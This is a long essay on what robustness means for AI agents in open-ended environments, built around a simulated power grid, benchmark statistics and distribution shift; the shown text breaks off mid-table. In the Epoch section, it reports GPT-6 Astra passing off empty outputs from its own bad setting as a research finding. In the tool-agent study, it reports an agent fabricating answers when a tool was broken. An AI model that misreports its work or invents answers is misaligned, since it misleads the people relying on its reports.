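# Robust agents in open-ended environments: what robustness means when the range of tasks is unbounded

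## Agents, environments and the ways a range of tasks can be unbounded

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions over time, such as a chess program or the software that drives a car. An agent is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when conditions change. Engineers usually check this by running the agent on a fixed set of tests and reporting a score. This works if the tests represent the conditions the agent will meet later. An open-ended environment keeps producing conditions that no fixed list or known set of probabilities describes. No fixed set of tests represents all of these conditions, so it is unclear what robustness means in such an environment or how to measure it.

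The problem becomes pressing when agents leave the laboratory. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, developers commonly train the agent in a simulator and then deploy it in the real world. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that the agent stops learning once it has mastered the simulated conditions, while the world keeps changing. Researchers now train agents to help run electric power grids, which are a hard case because a disturbance that no planner anticipated can black out a country.

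### A grid with 14 substations

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Their simulated grid is small enough to serve as a running example, with 14 substations, 20 transmission lines, 6 generators and 11 loads (the points where customers draw power). Each line has a thermal limit, and a line that stays overloaded may disconnect.

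The agent must reroute power before that happens. Inside a substation, lines, generators and loads attach to busbars, the conductors that join them electrically. With everything on one busbar, the substation acts as a single node. Moving some elements to a second busbar splits the node in two, which changes how power flows through the whole network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) recommends such switching because it relieves lines without using more expensive generators or changing customers' load. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) puts the number of possible actions on a grid of this size at about 1.46 × 10¹⁵, but Dmitruka and Freivalds let their agents choose from only 219.

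An agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in one run. On the grid, the reward rises with spare line capacity and longer survival, and falls with overloads, illegal actions and blackouts. During training the researchers discounted later rewards, so the agent learned to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away therefore counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

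A condition is one concrete version of the environment with every free setting fixed; many papers call it a level. In the power network example, it is a file that sets demand and generation for every five-minute step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) calls such a file a scenario. A scenario and the agent's actions together make an episode, so two agents can face the same condition and have very different episodes. The task distribution gives the probability that an agent meets each condition. Dmitruka and Freivalds had 1,004 files. They used 804 for training and tested on 100 of the rest, counting each equally.

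Each test run could last up to three weeks, or 6,048 steps. An agent that did nothing survived 1,584 steps on average and reached the end in 3 of the 100 runs. A neural network trained by trial and error averaged 3,884 steps and finished 37 runs. A small decision tree fitted to the network's choices averaged 4,728 steps and finished 59. The tree can handle many unseen demand curves, but Dmitruka and Freivalds want tests with more scenarios, and with component failures chosen to cause trouble, before anyone makes stronger claims about its robustness.

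### Free settings

Much of the research on varied environments uses a device from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*: the underspecified decision problem. An ordinary decision problem of this kind lists the states an environment can be in (S), the actions open to the agent (A), what the agent can observe, and the rewards. It also contains a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. Dennis and colleagues leave part of this blank. They add a set Θ of free settings and let the transition function depend on them:

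T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S),

where Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Choose a value θ from Θ and the blanks fill in. The result, M_θ, is one condition. The settings may change from step to step, so a complete choice can be a whole sequence of values, which suits a grid where demand moves every five minutes. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares the underspecified problem to a level editor, the tool with which players of a video game build their own levels.

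The programmer determines what Θ contains. As Jiang notes, every virtual environment comes from a program, and Θ is whatever that program can vary.

Let V_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π in condition θ, and let D be the task distribution. Ordinary testing estimates the average of V_θ(π) when θ is drawn from D. The tester decides what can vary and how probable each variation is, runs the agent in a sample of conditions, and uses the average return to predict how well the agent will do in use.

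### Five senses of "unbounded"

People call a range of tasks unbounded for at least five different reasons, and the reasons damage different parts of that procedure.

In the mildest sense of unbounded, Θ contains infinitely many conditions. The grid meets this definition because demand alone, at 11 loads over 6,048 steps, takes 66,528 numbers, each of which can vary continuously. A tester then cannot check every case, as a program can with tic-tac-toe, but can still sample. If the 100 test runs were independent draws from D, the tree's 59 completions put its true completion rate between roughly 49 and 69 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That interval is just as wide for infinitely many conditions as for a million. Jiang observes that random draws from a bigger space are less likely to hit the conditions an agent could learn most from, but more computing or a cleverer search can help.

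The problem is worse when nobody knows the task distribution. The grid files cover consumption and generation, but not how often storms bring down lines. Suppose (the figures are invented) that agent A completes 90 percent of ordinary weeks and 10 percent of weeks with a line down, while agent B completes 80 and 60 percent. A has the better average if a line is down in fewer than one week in six, and B does if it is down more often. Without an estimate of that frequency, a tester cannot rank the two agents by their average, however many weeks the simulator runs. Assuming that all conditions are equally likely does not solve this, because the assumption depends on how the conditions are measured. For example, a uniform distribution over megawatts of demand differs from a uniform distribution over the logarithm of demand.

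Dennis and colleagues connect this problem to decision theory's "decisions under ignorance", in which the chooser knows the possible outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Equal weighting follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, and planning for the worst case follows Wald's maximin rule. Their own method follows Savage's minimax regret, which compares the agent's result in each condition with the best result achievable in that condition. All three rules can be used without knowing D, but they can lead to different choices.

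A task distribution that is accurate today can also be wrong in ten years. The largest test network in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) is meant to approximate the French power system around 2035, and there would be little point in building it if today's patterns were going to last. After such a change, called a distribution shift, an agent's earlier test score no longer reliably predicts its performance, even though the score was correct for the distribution at the time of the test. Setting aside a fifth of the files for testing does not reveal the shift, because the training and test files come from the same collection.

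The decision tree may handle such drift poorly. One branch covers 89.6 percent of the samples and always prescribes the same switching action. The rules near the top of the tree check which elements are connected to which busbar, and thresholds on demand appear only further down. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules of this sort may work poorly when the busbar layout is the same but the electrical conditions differ, as they do when demand and generation change.

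Severity is separate from variety. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines, and the extra current raises the risk that they fail too. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) describes how such a cascade can disable the entire grid, so planners design networks to stay stable after the loss of any single line. A grid cannot lose more than all of its load, but the harm that a long outage does to the people behind those 11 loads has no limit that a tester could usefully specify.

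When outcomes have no practical upper limit on severity, the average from a test becomes unreliable. Suppose an ordinary run does 1 unit of damage and one run in a thousand does 10,000. The rare run adds 10 units to the expected damage, ten times as much as all the ordinary runs together, but about nine in ten tests of 100 runs won't include one. Simulated scores can make the danger look smaller still. In the grid test a blackout ends the run, so the score doesn't depend on whether the blackout would have lasted an hour or a week. The main penalty seems to be the reward that the agent would have collected afterwards. The do-nothing agent's worst run scored −9.0, against an average of 1,821.5.

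In the remaining sense, the range of tasks is unbounded because some conditions lie outside Θ, so the designer's settings cannot express them. For example, no choice of consumption and generation can represent a sensor that reports yesterday's line loading as today's, or a switch that acknowledges a command but does not move. Tests drawn from Θ cannot include such conditions. Kejrivwal and Thomas (2021), in *Reinforcing robustness of ai agents to open-world novelty*, similarly define an open world as one that is "not fully parameterized" and is open to changes that nobody anticipated. They contrast it with the board game Monopoly, where all variation comes from the dice and the other players. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise notes that a fixed dynamical system may generate many trajectories and still stay within a predefined space of possibilities.

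Any example of this last kind is slightly self-defeating, because once somebody has thought of the stuck switch, a programmer can add it to the simulator as another setting. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument in general form. A procedure that constructs novelties has to start from defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them, and these form "by definition, a closed world". Boult and colleagues therefore want a theory of novelty to provide ways of recognising novelty, but do not require a way of generating it.

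They also show that a new condition need not be harmful, so a tester can't tell how many conditions are dangerous by counting the unfamiliar ones. In the cart-pole exercise, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An agent tuned to one strength of gravity did just as well under other reasonable values, even though its internal simulations were wrong.

### Open-endedness as novelty plus learnability

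The word "open-ended" comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers wanted to measure and reproduce the perpetual novelty of biological evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines it formally, in a way that applies across the five senses. The definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on, and an observer who tries to predict them. The artifacts can be aircraft designs, research papers, successive versions of a game-playing policy, or the conditions that an environment generates. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer predicts a later one, X_T, and ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is.

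The system is novel if an observer who stops learning at any time t always has a less predictable artifact still to come. For every T > t there is some T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if a longer history always improves prediction. Whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system that meets both requirements is open-ended for that observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same pair.

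Two hypothetical televisions illustrate what the definition excludes. The first displays random static. Once an observer has learned the distribution of the static, each new frame is different but no harder to predict than the last. The second television occasionally switches to an arbitrary new kind of static. Each switch is a surprise, but the earlier kinds of static don't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. The simulated grid is like the first television. It may produce endless demand curves, but they offer no further novelty to an observer who has learned the statistics behind them.

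A system that keeps producing new and learnable things may still leave some possibilities unexplored. As Hughes and colleagues write, "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage." Their evidence comes from Go. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves, and their successive policies kept surprising human experts who had studied the earlier ones, so the sequence was open-ended to those experts. Other researchers then searched deliberately for weaknesses in reimplementations of AlphaZero and found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. The two inequalities allow this because they concern only how predictable a sequence is, not how much of the space of possibilities it has visited. For example, a system that generates increasingly strange demand patterns could satisfy both inequalities without ever disconnecting a line.

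The definition depends on the observer because ℓ(t, T) is the observer's prediction error, under the observer's own model and measure of loss. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but cannot learn from them, a student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien understands them and finds nothing new. The same is true in Go, where an oracle who already knows perfect play never finds AlphaZero novel, while an average player eventually can no longer learn from it.

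Open-endedness depends on the observer, but Hughes and colleagues argue that it is measurable once the observer is fixed. They require the observer to choose the measure of loss without knowledge of the system, and they leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on the time horizon. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended over that horizon.

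For robustness, the natural observer is whoever writes the tests, and the artifacts are the conditions an agent meets. Novelty then means that if a model of those conditions is frozen today, there will always be later conditions that it predicts worse. This is close to saying that the task distribution changes over time. Learnability is less certain to hold. A grid failure unrelated to any past event would violate it and so count against calling the grid open-ended, even though testers fear this kind of failure.

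Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a different objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, which is that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at its task. They call an environment open-ended only if sustained improvement requires a continuing supply of useful information. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

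They analyze bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward. Having infinitely many options does not guarantee open-endedness. If the options' average rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the average bit-equivalent after T steps is at most log T, which is far slower than growth proportional to T. So under both definitions, which otherwise disagree, an infinite supply is not enough for open-endedness.

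### Unforeseen by the agent and unforeseen by the designer

A disturbance can surprise only the agent, or it can also surprise the people who built and tested it. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) disabled single lines in a 14-substation grid to test how machine-learning models coped with network configurations outside their training distribution. Each missing line was new to the agent, but the researchers could list all 20 single-line cases.

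*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines system-centric generalization as the ability to handle situations new to the system, and developer-aware generalization as the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. The difference matters because a developer who knows which situations to expect can build in the answers, and the score then measures the developer's foresight along with the agent's ability. The paper uses "robustness" narrowly, to mean handling new points from a known distribution, and "flexibility" to mean coping with situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. By these definitions, the decision tree's 59 completed runs are evidence of robustness but not of flexibility.

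Definitions of novelty vary in strictness. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, counts a situation as novel if it violates assumptions in the agent's model of the world. A designer can meet this definition by choosing a disturbance from a prepared list. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues for a stricter standard, in which the task must never have appeared in the system's training or development.

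Keeping a test secret from the developer helps, up to a point. The test still contains only what its author thought of or what the author's generator can produce, and a generator is in effect a compressed list. Searching more of Θ can find disturbances that nobody had pictured. The Go programs' weakness may well have surprised their builders, but the winning strategies obeyed the rules of Go, so a search through legal play could find them. If Θ contains only demand and generation, however, no search within it will find the stuck switch.

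### An endless supply of mazes

Researchers often train agents to find their way to a goal in mazes generated by a program. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) describes a version in which the setting θ determines where the goal and the obstacles are, while the effect of a step and the reward stay the same in every maze. The number of mazes on a fixed board is finite. A board of 13 by 13 cells, each either wall or floor, allows 2¹⁶⁹ layouts, or about 7.5 × 10⁵⁰. If the board can grow without limit, there are infinitely many mazes.

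That makes the generator unbounded only in the mildest sense. Its code specifies the random rule for placing walls, so the task distribution is known, and the code stays the same, so the distribution does not drift. The worst that can happen to an agent is that it never finds the goal and misses a reward. Every maze the agent will ever face comes from the generator, so no condition lies beyond the settings. Dennis and colleagues do train a second program to pick harder mazes as the agent improves, which shifts the training distribution, but this shift is by design and stays within Θ.

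This changes if someone puts the agent to work in a real building, where floors get wet and doors need keys. The mazes vary only in how their walls are arranged, so more mazes would still have no wet floors or locked doors.

Building a richer generator helps for a while. POET, which evolves terrain alongside the simulated walkers that have to cross it, produces a long run of novel and learnable challenges, but Hughes and colleagues expect it to level off once its agents can solve every terrain that its settings allow. Jiang suggests going much further, to the space of all decision problems that can be written as programs, using a large language model trained on code to approximate it. Such a Θ would contain the wet floor and the stuck switch, along with nearly anything else a simulator can run. But defining this space would not establish how probable each task is in a particular agent's working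 life, so a tester would have no known task distribution.

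## Why a benchmark score does not carry over to an open-ended environment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare agents from different developers. Many readers also take the score as a forecast, so that an agent that passes 95 percent of the tests should get about 95 percent of its work right. That inference needs four premises:

1. The tests are independent draws, so each one adds new information.
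2. They come from the task distribution that the agent will meet in use.
3. That distribution stays still for as long as the agent is in service.
4. Nobody has fitted the agent to the tests, either in training or by picking the version that happened to score best.

If all four hold, the inference is sound, even if the tester does not know how the agent works and Θ contains infinitely many conditions. This is the best general argument for benchmarks, but a good score still guarantees less than most people would guess.

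### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is p. Its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which a clean sheet would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent has no failures in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. An agent that makes one decision on a power grid every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so this limit still allows about 32 failures a year. The agent may never fail, but the tester has no good grounds for ruling out a failure about every twelve days.

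Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one failure a year takes about 315,000 tests without a failure. Most benchmarks are far smaller. Passing all 500 problems in a benchmark lowers the bound only to 0.6 percent. An estimate of conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few percent of conditions, relies on only a few percent of the tests.

### Independent tests

Testers can easily overstate their evidence by counting tests that are not independent. Ten thousand consecutive grid decisions cover less than 35 days, which is fewer than two of the three-week runs that Dmitruka and Freivalds used. If demand was mild that month, it was mild for nearly all of the decisions. A cautious tester would count runs instead, and two runs without a failure give an upper bound of 78 percent on the share of runs that fail.

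Most cases are less extreme. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which agents repair faults in real software. Its 500 problems come from only 12 code repositories, as Epoch AI's review *SWE-bench Verified* notes, and two problems from one repository share programmers, conventions and sometimes the same files. Survey statisticians have a rule for this. If tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n tests are worth about

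n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 equal groups and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the 500 problems tell a tester about as much as 100 problems from 100 different repositories would.

The same agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time, because language models choose their words partly at random and the tools they call sometimes break. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, counts this randomness among the main obstacles to reproducible evaluation. Running one problem 64 times measures the randomness well, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other problems.

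Independence is the easiest of the four premises to secure because it is largely up to the tester. With a simulator, the tester can draw a new condition for every run and count each run once. But failures can still be dependent when the agent is in use. If several control rooms run copies of one agent, a condition that makes one copy fail may make them all fail at the same time.

### Tests drawn from the conditions of use

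Let P be the distribution of conditions in testing and Q the distribution in use. The total-variation distance between them is the largest disagreement they can have about the probability of any set of conditions A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The conditions in which the agent fails are one such set, so

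failure rate in use ≤ failure rate in testing + TV(P, Q).

The same bound holds if the agent fails only some of the time in a given condition. With a distance of 0.05, the ceiling on the failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure rises from 0.03 percent to about 5 percent, or from 32 failures a year to about 5,300. More testing barely helps, because even unlimited tests from P without a failure would leave the ceiling at 5 percent. Leaving storms out of the tests is enough to create a distance of 0.05 if storms occupy 18 days of a real year. The bound also limits only how often the agent fails, not how much damage a failure does.

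The video game Slay the Spire illustrates the bound. The player builds a deck of cards and fights through a series of battles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent of runs at the basic difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest. If somebody tested it only on basic games and then used it where one game in twenty was of the hardest kind, the distance would be 0.05, so the bound would allow failures to rise from 2 percent to at most 7 percent. The actual failure rate would be 6.05 percent.

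The 5 percent bound is pessimistic. The failure rate reaches it only if the agent fails in practically all of the conditions that the tests left out or made too rare, and a capable agent will handle many of them. A tester who knows more about the conditions of use can also set a tighter bound. If no condition is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, here 0.3 percent, or about 315 failures a year. Unlike the total-variation bound, this one improves with further testing. But it no longer holds if even one condition met in use had no chance of appearing in the tests, and an open-ended environment keeps producing such conditions.

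Benchmarks often differ from open-ended environments by design, because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason why AI systems can exceed human scores on many benchmarks while their economic effect grows more slowly. They instead tested models on the work of their own employer, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They gave six models 11 tasks each in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, with one attempt per task and no human help. The researchers graded the output by the standard they apply to staff.

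GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models under study. An automatic grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could easily have passed this experiment.

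Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on this index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but the two scored equally on Epoch's own work. In November, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, and that neither model met the standard for an employee.

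Seventeen points is a large gap, but the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round was about as small, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks (again an invented figure), the 95 percent margin of error on the gap would be almost 17 points. So the comparison is good evidence that models with the same index score can perform differently at work, but weaker evidence of how large the difference is.

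A higher benchmark score is not evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 professional fields, including law, chip design and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite judging it poor at software engineering. A single overall score hides such differences. When Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

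The case for carrying a benchmark score over to real work is strongest when the tests are taken from that work. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. Part of the rise may come from better scaffolding, the software around a model that supplies its tools and memory. A score always measures a model and its scaffolding together, so a customer who runs the model with different scaffolding is in effect using a different agent.

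### A distribution that stays still

Even a perfect sample of this year's work may not represent next year's. If the distribution moves by at most 0.005 a month in total variation, it may have moved by 0.05 after ten months, which puts the ceiling on failures back at 5 percent. Regular retesting keeps the drift since the last test small, provided that the tester draws new tests from current conditions each time. This works well for slow change, but it doesn't protect against a sudden one, such as a software supplier withdrawing a tool that the agent relies on.

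Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of change in language models that answer questions by calling software tools, for example to find a place on a map or do a calculation. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, they trained one agent by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper format. They used 6,050 training samples and trained until both agents were nearly perfect in a static setting, where the tools and rules in testing matched those in training. Then they changed the setting, with 880 test samples in all.

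Some of the changes look trivial. A familiar tool keeps its name, but its description now includes an instruction not to use it. Calling a tool returns a message that it is obsolete, with the name of a replacement. The documentation reverses the order in which two tools must run. In the harshest test, a necessary tool fails and has no substitute, so the agent should tell the user that the task is impossible. The table gives the change in accuracy from the static setting, in percentage points. For the broken tool, it gives the percentage of cases in which the agent correctly refused.

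| Agent | Familiar tool forbidden | Tool replaced | Order reversed | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuned, 200 steps | −67.7 | −48.2 | −39.9 | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned, 800 steps | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned with disturbed examples, 800 steps | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Fine-tuning on the static setting made the agent more sensitive to change than the original model. Lv and colleagues say robustness declines as training continues, but on these tests the losses are largest at 200 steps and somewhat smaller at 800. The original model may also have had less accuracy to lose. Still, an agent with a nearly perfect static score lost about half of it when it was no longer allowed to use one familiar tool, and no one could have predicted that drop from the static score.

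The agent trained by reinforcement learning coped better with misleading names and replaced tools, but its accuracy also dropped steeply when the order was reversed. When faced with the broken tool, the fine-tuned agent usually answered as though the error message were ordinary data. The reinforcement-learning agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to training in which every problem had a solution, so only answering was ever rewarded. A grid agent with the same habit would notice that a switch had not moved and go on planning as if it had.

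The last row of the table shows a remedy. Replacing 30 percent of the training examples with disturbed versions, each paired with the right response, nearly removed the losses, but each kind of example mostly helped only with its own kind of disturbance. Examples of misleading feedback alone cut the loss from a replaced tool to 3.2 points but left correct refusals at 1.7 percent. Examples of hopeless tasks alone raised correct refusals to 99.2 percent but left the loss from a replaced tool at 36.5 points. One exception was that examples with reworded tool names also cut the loss from a reversed order, from 28.0 to 10.6 points.

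The training examples did not copy the test variations, but they came from some of the same families, including redirected tools and fatal errors. The repaired agent was therefore prepared for disturbances that its designers had already thought of. These results come from one small model in an artificial setting, and the strongest current models may lose much less. Still, the experiment shows that a score near 100 percent is compatible with very different results after a change, so the score alone is not enough to predict how an agent will perform when its environment changes.

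### An agent not fitted to the tests

Early researchers working on game-playing agents often ignored this last premise by training and testing an agent on the same games. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) measured the consequences in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They built CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the new levels than on the old, and a gap remained even at 16,000. In a later suite of 16 games with generated levels, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in some games.

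Those experiments isolate the effect of overfitting unusually well because the training and test levels came from the same generator and so had the same distribution. The agents still scored higher on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Training on more levels removed this gap, but only for levels from the same generator.

An agent can also become fitted to tests it never trains on. Suppose a developer builds k versions, runs them all on the same n tests and keeps one that passes every test. The chance that some version with failure rate p passes them all by luck is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ, so the ceiling on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about ln(k/0.05)/n. With 100 versions and 10,000 tests, it rises from 3 to 7.6 in 10,000, or from 32 failures a year to about 80. This increase is modest, which is a fair defence of reusing a benchmark. But the calculation holds only if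 the developer settles on the versions before seeing any results. If the developer studies the failures and builds the next version to avoid them, the ceiling can rise much further.

A benchmark score carries over least well when the answers get into the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened to a benchmark of 500 software problems. The problems and their fixes are public, and language models are trained on public code. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. The Google model reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description.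 In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced it.

The tests were also flawed. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved reliably and found serious defects in 59.4 percent. More than a third of the 138 had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. One set of tests, for example, required a particular function name that the problem description did not give, so correct repairs failed.

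Those percentages amount to about 82 defective problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, an agent lacking that knowledge could score at most about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. A score above 84 percent would suggest leaked answers more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, a year and a half after publishing it, and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

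The successor stopped being a useful measure sooner. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If only 70 percent of the problems are sound, an agent that passes 80 percent must be passing some broken ones. It may pass them without leaked answers, because "broken" includes problems whose tests accept an incomplete repair, and OpenAI had found leaks rarer and milder than in the older benchmark. Either way, those passes are not evidence of programming ability.

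New tests are the natural defence against memorisation. Mantell and Stewart describe such a check with Slay the Spire, a game nearly ten years old that models have been trained on a great deal of text about. The researchers also had the models play a sequel released in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at its hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the result can't be compared with the win rate on the original, but a model that had merely memorised advice about the old game would probably have done worse. A test does not stay new, however, and people keep changing it. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. This keeps the test useful for tracking progress, but the average score no longer estimates how much of Epoch's routine work a model can do, because the test leaves out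 the work that models have mastered.

### Can many benchmarks predict a new task?

Defenders of benchmarks can concede most of this and reply that nobody has to rely on a single one. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, argues that a good benchmark should show more than whether AI can do one specific task. A model that does well on many unrelated benchmarks presumably has abilities that will help with the next task too. Large differences between models do seem to carry over to new tasks. Models with freely downloadable weights trail the leading closed models by six or seven months on Epoch's index for cybersecurity, and they also did worse at Epoch's office work, where they struggled even with well-defined tasks. The index did not predict a smaller difference between two models at the very top.

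Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the reply into a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as specialised knowledge or depth of reasoning, and used a language model to rate thousands of questions from 63 tasks on every scale. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. They also trained a predictor that estimates a model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings alone.

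This predictor improves on an average score because it can account for a new mix of tasks. If next year's work requires more reasoning and less knowledge, the forecast changes to match. The researchers tested the predictor by leaving out whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, while building it. It predicted success on the omitted material better than two other methods that learned from the wording of the questions, and its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar material.

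The forecasts may not hold beyond the tested range. The predictor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which cannot extend a trend past its training data. It treats any demand above the highest level in that data as if it were at that level. The forecasts leave out any demand that has no scale. The held-out benchmarks also resembled the remaining ones, since all of them consisted of written questions with checkable answers.

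So the reply makes the original inference again, with benchmarks in place of single tests, and needs the same premises. It also has far fewer benchmarks than tests to draw on. Even if a method predicted success well on each of 20 benchmarks, and these were a random sample of everything an agent might have to do, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of benchmarks where the method fails would still be about 14 percent.

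Scores on separate questions also reveal little about how an agent will perform on long tasks, where, as Xu points out, small errors compound. A three-week run on the simulated grid takes 6,048 decisions. If errors were independent and a single one ended the run, an agent that got 99.99 percent of its decisions right would finish only 55 percent of its runs. If it could correct its mistakes, it might finish nearly all its runs with the same score on single decisions.

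## Average, worst case, regret and tail: rival definitions of robustness

A failure rate is an average, which is only one way to summarize an agent's results across many conditions. Engineers and decision theorists also use the worst result, the largest regret, or the average over the worst part of the range. Each is a reasonable definition of "robust", but they lead to different conclusions even in an example with three agents and four conditions.

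### Four formulas and one table

V_θ(π) is again the expected return of policy π in condition θ, and D the task distribution. V*_θ is the highest expected return that any policy can get in θ. The four criteria are:

- expected return: Σ_θ D(θ) V_θ(π)
- worst-case return: min_θ V_θ(π)
- largest regret: max_θ [V*_θ − V_θ(π)]
- conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α: (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u(π) du

Here q_u(π) is the u-th quantile of the agent's returns, so CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction α of conditions. Higher values are better for every measure except regret. The minimax-regret rule selects the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

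Suppose a grid operator has tried three agents in four equally likely weeks: a mild week, a busy week, a week with a power line down, and a week in which a storm has wrecked most of the network. The figures are invented.

| | Mild | Busy | Line down | Storm | Average | Worst case | Largest regret | CVaR, worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 90 | 60 | 10 | | | | |
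| Agent A | 100 | 85 | 10 | 0 | 48.75 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
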